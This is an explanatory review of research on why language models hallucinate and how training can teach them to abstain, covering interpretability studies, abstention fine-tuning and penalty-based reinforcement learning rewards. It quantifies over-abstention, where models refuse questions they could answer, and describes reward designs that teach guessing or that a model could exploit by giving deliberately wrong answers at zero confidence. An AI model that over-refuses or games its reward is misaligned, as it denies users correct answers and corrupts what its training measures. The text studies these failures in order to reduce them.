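They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They compared how often each feature was active on known and on unknown names. Some features were active almost only on one kind. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and San Francisco, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film *20 Angry Men* and even the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the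 middle layers, well before the model produces an answer.

To test for causation, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the activations x at the name and the tokens that follow the question:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets how strongly a feature is added. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer some of them without intervention, and nearly all when the researchers added the unknown-name feature. Adding that feature also made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model so that it could no longer represent the unknown-name direction, it declined far less often. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, where it had previously abstained.

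They also found a plausible mechanism. To recall a fact, later parts of the model retrieve information from the name's position. The unknown-name feature weakened those parts' attention to the name, and the known-name feature strengthened it.

The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, but their features also controlled abstention in the chat version. Apparently, pretraining had taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected this distinction to declining to answer. That supports the view that models can be trained to abstain. But the connection was loose, since the model leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked it directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name.

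Recognising a name is not the same as knowing a particular fact about it, so they also looked for a feature that predicts errors. In an earlier Gemma model, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on phrases saying, for example, that a cause "remains under investigation". This is only a correlation, since they did not test whether changing the feature changes the answers.

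### The default "can't answer" pathway

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified map of which features influence which others as the model produces a word, then checked parts of the map by turning features up or down.

The model didn't recognise the name "Michael Batkin". Given a plain sentence to complete about his sport, it wrote "pickleball", but when a user asked the same thing in a chat, it replied that it could find no such sports figure. The map of the model's features suggested that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that switch this group off, and the model then answers.

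The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply.

The default can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer. When they asked about a less famous author, it declined without any intervention. Familiarity with Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default. This may help explain some invented citations, although one case can't show how many.

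The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get these effects. Boosting the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They inferred that their map covers only part of the mechanism. They also chose their examples from cases where their method worked.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Neither experiment explains why a model with a signal that it doesn't know the answer so often answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no known answer and questions about a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

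They measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first token:

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

The models tend to answer when Δ is zero or more and to abstain when it is negative. The sign of Δ matched what they wrote in 97.6% of cases. Δ also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Yet it was zero or more for 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model. Nguyen and colleagues call this false commitment.

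To find the components responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's components and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to close every gate and, separately, to open every gate. Most gates followed the pressure. They labelled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. These made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The commitment-promoting ones were mostly in earlier layers, and the abstention-promoting ones tended to come later.

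Next they multiplied the output of each group. The table gives the average over the ten models. False abstention is the share of answerable questions on which a model leaned towards abstaining.

| Components amplified | Strength | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | Up to 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting | Up to 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |

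These components influence whether the models abstain. Amplifying the ones that promote abstention cut false commitment by 9.9 percentage points but raised false abstention by 9.5. The models became more cautious in general, with little sign that they got better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

At strengths of 10 and above, amplifying the commitment-promoting components brought false abstention close to zero, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left false commitment well above zero. Raising the strength of the abstention-promoting components from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Models rescale their activations between layers, so once a component is far larger than the rest, amplifying it more has little further effect.

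Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer because the corrective signal comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier push towards an answer. The results from moderately strengthening that signal fit this account. The results from extreme strengthening fit it less well, because a thousandfold increase should have fixed the problem if weakness were the only cause. A model distorted that much is also a poor guide to normal operation. When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. Those components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, as well as promoting commitment to an answer.

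Reading the components without changing them gives the better evidence that the models had more information about whether a question was answerable than they used in their decisions. In 81.4% of cases, a small classifier trained on the components' activity correctly decided whether to answer, which was 12.2 percentage points better than the sign of Δ. It also cut false abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier using a similar number of randomly chosen components had an average AUROC of about 0.76, against 0.86 for the selected ones, so some of the information is spread through the model.

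Semantic entropy did little better than chance on these questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. It was designed to detect answers whose meaning changes from sample to sample, but a model can give the same unsupported answer every time to a question that has no answer. The experiment also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, so its results don't directly explain why a model invents a birthday.

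### From small models to the largest ones

Most of the experiments on internal activity used models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, because outsiders can inspect and alter only models whose parameters are public. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but altering them had weaker effects than in the 2B model. If the effects keep weakening as models grow, a single feature may have little control over a very large model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their search on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where the classifier again beat the models' own inclination, by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but they amplified components only in the ten smaller models.

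Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has a mechanism like the one in Gemma, but it is only one model and is several generations old. Many newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can change their approach many times as they do. A measurement taken before the first token may therefore be less informative about them.

Evidence about the largest models has to come from their answers. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining whenever two of GPT-5's answers to a question disagreed removed about two-thirds of its errors but only about a seventh of its right answers. GPT-5's answers therefore varied much more when it was wrong than when it was right, although it had given most of the wrong ones without any sign of doubt. This agrees with the semantic entropy results from smaller models, but it doesn't show whether the same internal mechanism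 is responsible.

### Missing or unused self-knowledge

When models invent arbitrary answers, the evidence suggests mainly that they have information about their own ignorance and don't use it. Their answers to the same question vary when they are guessing, and classifiers can detect from their activations that a question is unanswerable even when the models answer it. In Gemma, changing such a signal was enough to make the model abstain instead of inventing an answer.

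But the information is far from complete. An AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one looks at least as reliable. In the Karpathy case, the model did use its signal, but the signal tracked whether the name was familiar, while the question depended on a particular fact. And when a model has thoroughly learned a falsehood, its answers agree with each other and self-knowledge may be missing altogether.

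Training can therefore connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know", as post-training seems to have done with unfamiliar names. This should remove many invented answers while losing few correct ones. Training can also improve the signal, which would be necessary to remove the rest without losing many correct answers, but how far it can do so is a separate question.

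## Training on examples of abstention

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has internal signs that it lacks the answer. Developers collect questions, write the reply they want for each, and train the model to predict those replies token by token. Chatbots learn much of their question-answering style at this stage.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that instruction tuning was causing hallucinations. An ordinary training set has an answer for every question, including those the model can't answer, so it teaches the model to guess. They proposed adding examples whose replies admit uncertainty. These examples help only if they are paired with questions the model would get wrong, which differ from one model to the next.

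### Labelling the questions

To find out which questions a model can answer, researchers test it. The usual procedure is:

1. Take a large set of factual questions with reference answers.
2. Sample several answers to each question from the model, typically ten.
3. Label a question "known" if the share of right answers reaches a chosen cut-off, and "unknown" if it doesn't.
4. Write the target replies. For a known question, this is one of the model's own right answers. For an unknown one, it is a fixed sentence such as "I don't know".
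5. Fine-tune the model on these examples and test it on new questions, preferably in new subjects.

The table shows the labels for four questions at three cut-offs, with invented results.

| Question | Right answers out of ten | Cut-off 10% | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | Known | Known | Known |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 7 | Known | Known | Unknown |
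| When did the Suez Canal open? | 2 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| When did a certain small museum open? | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With the lowest cut-off, the model learns to abstain only on the museum question. With the highest, it learns to abstain on three of the four questions, including one it usually gets right. The cut-off works like the confidence threshold t, because the share of right answers estimates the model's chance of being right.

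Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a model's chance of getting a question right. A model with a 90% chance will get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a cut-off of 100% labels nearly two-thirds of such questions unknown. A model with a 5% chance will get at least one right about 40% of the time, and a cut-off of 10% then labels the question known.

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also tried a method that has no cut-off and turns every sampled answer into a separate training example. The question about *Middlemarch* would appear seven times with the right answer and three times with "I don't know" in place of the wrong ones. If the model learns these proportions and then gives its most probable reply, it should abstain roughly when its wrong answers would outnumber its right ones.

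### Three early experiments

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler test, with one answer per question instead of ten. They trained three open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In their main version, they kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model had got the question right. In another version, they replaced the answer to each question the model had got wrong with an expression of ignorance.

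They tested the second version on ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as which country a politician is a citizen of. They trained on 15 subject areas and held back 16 others. In the areas it had trained on, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. In the new areas, it answered 30% and got 76% of those right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning answered everything and got 67% right in the old areas and 42% in the new ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, abstention training cut wrong answers in the new areas from 58% to 7% of all questions, but also cut right answers from 42% to 23%.

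Yang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, with a cut-off of 10%. They measured "prudence", which is roughly how often the model abstains when it has no right answer to give, and "over-conservativeness", which is how often it abstains on questions it answered correctly before training. The second test set in the table, a subset of Natural Questions, consists of real Google queries.

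| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, Google queries | Over-conservativeness, Google queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| Cut-off of 10% | 47.7% | 9.9% | 31.0% | 9.8% |
| Same, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 51.1% | 13.6% |
| Every sample used | 67.7% | 15.9% | 64.7% | 24.4% |

On TriviaQA, training with the simple cut-off beat the instruction on both measures, so it did more than make the model cautious. The more complex methods got the model to admit ignorance on more of the questions it couldn't answer, but most of them also reduced the number it answered correctly. Training hardly affected other work, such as summaries and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 before training and 8.56 after training on every sample.

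Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used nearly ten times as many examples and the strictest possible cut-off. They labelled a question known only if the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answered it correctly in all ten attempts, and 45% of the test questions qualified. After training, the model answered 28.6% of all test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It abstained on the rest, made up of 46.2% that it didn't know and 19.2% that it did. It answered only about a third of the questions, and about 83% of those answers were right.

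Cheng and colleagues also built a model with adjustable caution. They combined the training sets from ten cut-offs and put the required confidence level in each prompt, so users can change it without retraining the model.

### Labels that fit the model

A label can be wrong for a model in two ways. The target may be "I don't know" for a question the model can answer, which suppresses a right answer, or it may be a specific fact the model hasn't learned, which trains the model to state things it has no basis for.

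Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral and Baichuan2, two other models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2's right answers fell from 28.6% of all questions to 18.4% with Mistral's labels and 8.9% with Baichuan2's, while its needless abstentions rose from 19.2% to 27.7% and 36.4%. The researchers conclude that labels have to be specific to the model. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the borrowed sets also had more questions labelled unknown, which would make any model more cautious. A fairer comparison would have kept the proportion of unknown questions the same.

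The evidence is better on the opposite mistake, training a model to state facts it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They called a fact unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S only if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, always with the correct answer as the target.

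The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

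K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning an unknown fact thus lowers accuracy about as much as learning a known one raises it. In the most extreme case, the model trained for 50 passes on unknown facts alone. Its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the peak. The model could not abstain in these tests, so Gekhman and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

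The damage has at least two explanations. Sun and colleagues found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a model may give them to the wrong questions. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it imitates the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those replies stated facts confidently, the model will make up a fact and state it confidently too.

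Kang's result also explains why abstention training can work. If the unfamiliar questions in the training set are paired with "I don't know", the same imitation makes the model abstain. The result also means that developers can cause hallucinations with a training set in which every answer is true. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Llama 2 on the reference answers to all 8,000 questions, roughly a quarter of which it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on a set of easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%, while the versions trained to abstain scored about 96%.

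Strict labels also remove useful training examples. Gekhman and colleagues got the highest accuracy by training on facts that the model recalled sometimes but not always. Training only on facts it always recalled gave lower accuracy. A cut-off of 100% labels many of the sometimes-recalled facts unknown and replaces their answers with "I don't know".

### Over-abstention

Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score measures over-abstention directly, and it can be calculated from the figures for the other two experiments. For example, before training, Zhang and colleagues' largest model correctly answered 41.5% of the questions in the old subject areas. The trained model chose to answer 44% of the questions, and the original had got 78.5% of those right, which is 34.5% of all the questions. The trained model therefore abstained on the other 7% that the original had got right, or 17% of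 the original's correct answers.

| Experiment | Test questions | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, answers replaced | ParaRel, old subject areas | 17% |
| | ParaRel, new subject areas | 40% |
| Yang and colleagues, every sample used | TriviaQA | 16% |
| | Google queries | 24% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cut-off of 100% | TriviaQA | 43% |

The last figure is the most striking because it counts only questions that the model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. The strict cut-off probably caused this result. It made "I don't know" the target for more than half of the training questions, and it often gave opposite labels to questions that the model knew about equally well. When a model can't tell which of these questions have which label, the safest prediction is the more common target, which here was "I don't know".

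Cheng and colleagues recovered most of the lost answers with a further stage of training on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. For known questions, the better reply was the right answer and the worse one was "I don't know". This raised right answers from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, although justified abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Larger models also did better. With fine-tuning alone, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 replied appropriately to 80.6% of questions, compared with 74.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. (An appropriate reply is a right answer or an abstention on a question labelled unknown.)

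This combined score can hide over-abstention. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 55% on the smaller model's TriviaQA test, because 55% of the questions are labelled unknown. Raising the cut-off increases that share, so it would raise this model's score too. Cheng and colleagues report that higher cut-offs make the model more "truthful", but at least part of the improvement may come from this effect.

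### Judging knowledge or recognising a type of question

A model could learn to make fewer errors without learning to judge its own knowledge. If it often got questions about minor politicians wrong in training, it could learn to abstain on all such questions. That rule would not help it on other subjects, so it is important to test the model on subjects that were not in its training examples.

Some early results that look like excellent transfer are easy to get this way. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on questions with no possible answer, such as the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. The largest abstained on 96% to 98% of them, but the test included no answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. Cheng and colleagues' model abstained on 98% of questions about invented entities, but before that training it already abstained on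 92% when told that it could say "I don't know". An unfamiliar name is an easy signal to use, as the experiments on Gemma's features for unknown names showed.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned models to estimate the probability that a given answer was right, rather than to abstain. They used about 20,000 answers marked right or wrong, but about 1,000 worked almost as well. The estimates were about as good in the social sciences, which the training data barely covered, as in other subjects. They also kept most of their quality when models trained on multiple-choice questions were tested on open ones, or the reverse, though moving from multiple-choice to open questions was harder.

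To find out what the models had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers with other, incorrect ones, kept the original marks, and repeated the training. The marks no longer depended on the answer shown, so a model could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. It still did surprisingly well, about as well as a small classifier that used the original model's activations, but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognising types of question therefore accounts for a good part of the result, but not all of it.

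The rest of what the models learned wasn't necessarily self-knowledge either. After training, Mistral 7B predicted the errors of Llama 2 7B better than Llama 2 7B predicted its own. But in the earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, each of two models was slightly better at predicting its own successes. Both results are possible if the skill is mostly judging whether an answer is plausible, and a model has a small advantage in judging its own answers. The training data still has to mark the answering model's own answers right or wrong, but another model can learn to judge which of them are likely to be right.

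Newer results on transfer are less encouraging. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on questions about dates, each paired with a passage. Some questions had no answer. One asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, but she had divorced in 1965. Questions were labeled as unanswerable based on the passage, not on what the model knew, so this training teaches a model to notice when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

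They then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on other subjects. SQuAD also consists of questions about passages, MMLU of exam questions, and HellaSwag of questions about how an everyday scene continues. The table shows the numbers of questions before and after fine-tuning on the easier half of the date questions.

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Justified abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
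| SQuAD | 1,531 | 193 → 1,062 | 19 → 330 |
| MMLU | About 240 | 17 → 42 | 60 → 92 |
| HellaSwag | 240 | 7 → 33 | 44 → 134 |

The training carried over well to the other passage-based test, but on MMLU and HellaSwag the model still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions, and more than two-thirds of its abstentions were unnecessary. This would be expected if it had mainly learned to recognise one kind of gap. A smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained further with reinforcement learning almost stopped abstaining on all three tests.

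Even on the date questions, fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter model answer more of the unanswerable ones. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, and the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything. The result suggests that a model can learn how often to abstain more easily than it can learn which questions to abstain on, though these models are tiny by current standards and larger ones may be less sensitive to the mix.

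Terven and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, in October 2026. They left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to grade its answers, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The system showed an answer only if the estimated chance that the answer was right exceeded a stated threshold. For comparison, they used the original model's P(True), adjusted to match how often the model was right.

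On new TriviaQA questions, the trained marker raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose from about 16% to 26%, while wrong ones stayed below 5%. Training therefore improved how well the system separates right answers from wrong ones, since simply showing more answers would have added errors. The result is also good evidence that training can extract more information about a model's reliability than asking the model does.

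The improvement only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The marker still beat P(True), but when errors were penalised according to the stated thresholds, it scored below a system that never answers. Cheng and colleagues' models, trained on TriviaQA, had the same problem with Google queries. The best model replied appropriately to 72.3% of the questions, but answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 75.4%. Google queries are harder for these models, and training on trivia did not make them abstain often enough to account for that.

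## Training with penalties for wrong answers

Training on examples of abstention requires someone to decide in advance which questions a model should leave unanswered, and those labels go out of date as the model learns. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The model attempts each question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. It is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and factual questions with a reference answer. Companies use it to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. (Developers can also learn a reward from people's preferences, which has problems of its own.)

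### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of replies to the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

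Suppose a group of eight replies has one right answer, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125. The lucky right answer is 0.875 above it, and the other seven, including the abstention, are 0.125 below it, so training makes the abstention less likely. If none of the eight is right, every reward is 0 and nothing changes, so this reward never makes abstention more likely.

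In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. When they trained it with a right-or-wrong reward, it quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same loss on problems that can't be answered. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers after one is erased, and asks which number is missing. The edit deleted the fact that the run starts at 1, so many answers fit. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

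Shi and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8% after training. The models' average abstention rate on unanswerable questions could not fall far, since it was at most about 20% before training.

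The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with this version.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable word problems | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
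| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The largest losses are in the last column, which covers only 40 problems. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by no more than five points. The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

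The factual result is less impressive than it looks, because all of those questions were unanswerable. The reward teaches a model to notice missing information, but it still encourages guessing on answerable problems that are too hard for the model, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0 there.

### Three outcomes, three rewards

A wrong answer has to score less than an abstention if training is to discourage guessing on hard questions as well. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

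If wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group of replies, the mean reward is then negative and an abstention scores above it. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, an abstention scores below the mean. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the mean is negative when the share of right answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L), the confidence threshold t. Comparing the replies in a group therefore pushes the model towards the right choice between answering and abstaining on each question, without a separate estimate of its chance of success.

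Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG's test questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
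| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. Over four sets of questions, the share of right answers fell by an average of 7.8 points, while errors fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

The team also tried rewarding abstention. Giving half a point for "I don't know" cut errors to 15.8% but lowered right answers to about 50%. In another version, the model earned a full point for abstaining on questions it had never got right in 256 attempts before training. It made slightly more errors on CRAG than a model trained with the plain three-way reward. The researchers think this happened because the set of questions marked as unknown stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

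Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty, an approach they call reinforced hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, the model learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and 95% of the answers it gave were right.

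They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell from about 89% to 63%, so the model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided. This is a bad trade for someone doing homework, but it makes sense under a penalty of 10, where preventing one error is worth losing up to ten right answers.

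### One model for many penalties

Each of these models has a fixed level of caution. A single model with a threshold the user could set would be more convenient, but the obvious way to train one has worked badly.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B with a random threshold t for each question. They stated t in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The model learned to abstain more in general, but the threshold had almost no effect on when it abstained. It even declined questions at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

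Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result when they trained one model on penalties from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 among models trained separately. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better. When Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on three thresholds, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered its coverage by about two points.

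Terven and colleagues point out that the threshold t affects training only when a group of replies contains both answers and abstentions. They score a right answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. If every reply in a group is an answer, changing t moves all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the change. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, has the same effect on Wu's penalties, so this may explain part of that failure too.

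Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. They had the model answer every question and state its confidence q, and calculated what that confidence would earn on average over all thresholds. The model counts as answering at thresholds up to q and as abstaining above it. On a rescaled version of the reward, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the averages are:

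- right answer: q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = 2q − q²
- wrong answer: −q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = −q²

One reward now covers every level of caution, and a user can choose the threshold after training.

### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had reached the same formula earlier that year from the theory of forecasting. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), starts from the plain reward and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

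reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Substituting these values gives 2q − q² and −q², as before.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q = p, so a model scores highest on average when it states its confidence honestly. Its average score is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

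Under RLCR, an answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3² = 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, and 0.09 − 0.6² = −0.27 if it states 90%. A plain right-or-wrong reward averages 0.30 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the exaggeration. RLCR only weakly discourages small exaggerations, though, since stating 40% lowers the average reward by only 0.01.

The c at the front of the formula is essential because without it, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Other ways of scoring confidence, such as a logarithmic score, also reward honesty but can bring this problem back. With a logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that this can't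 happen with the squared error, because the amount it can subtract is limited.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering usually requires two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other tests, including trivia, science and mathematics.

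| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. It was only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69.

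The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its error was still just 0.09.

Wu and colleagues used the formula to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

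| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, scored confidence | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model judged its own answers more accurately than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it had trained on mathematics with this reward, whereas Wu and colleagues only asked GPT-5 to state its confidence as a percentage.

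### Collapse into constant abstention

Another advantage of scoring confidence is that it never rewards the model for declining to answer. A model that is allowed to abstain can learn to do so every time.

If a group of eight replies contains seven wrong answers scored −1 and one abstention scored 0, the mean is −0.875. The abstention is 0.875 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.125 below it, so training makes abstention much more likely, as it should on a question the model can't answer. But the same parameters produce the replies to every question. If most questions are too hard, the quickest way to raise the score is a general shift towards "I don't know", which also makes abstention more likely on questions the model could have answered.

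Once the model almost always abstains, it has few chances to recover. A right answer would score well above the group's mean, but the model rarely samples one. If it answers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight replies contain any answer. When all eight replies are abstentions, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

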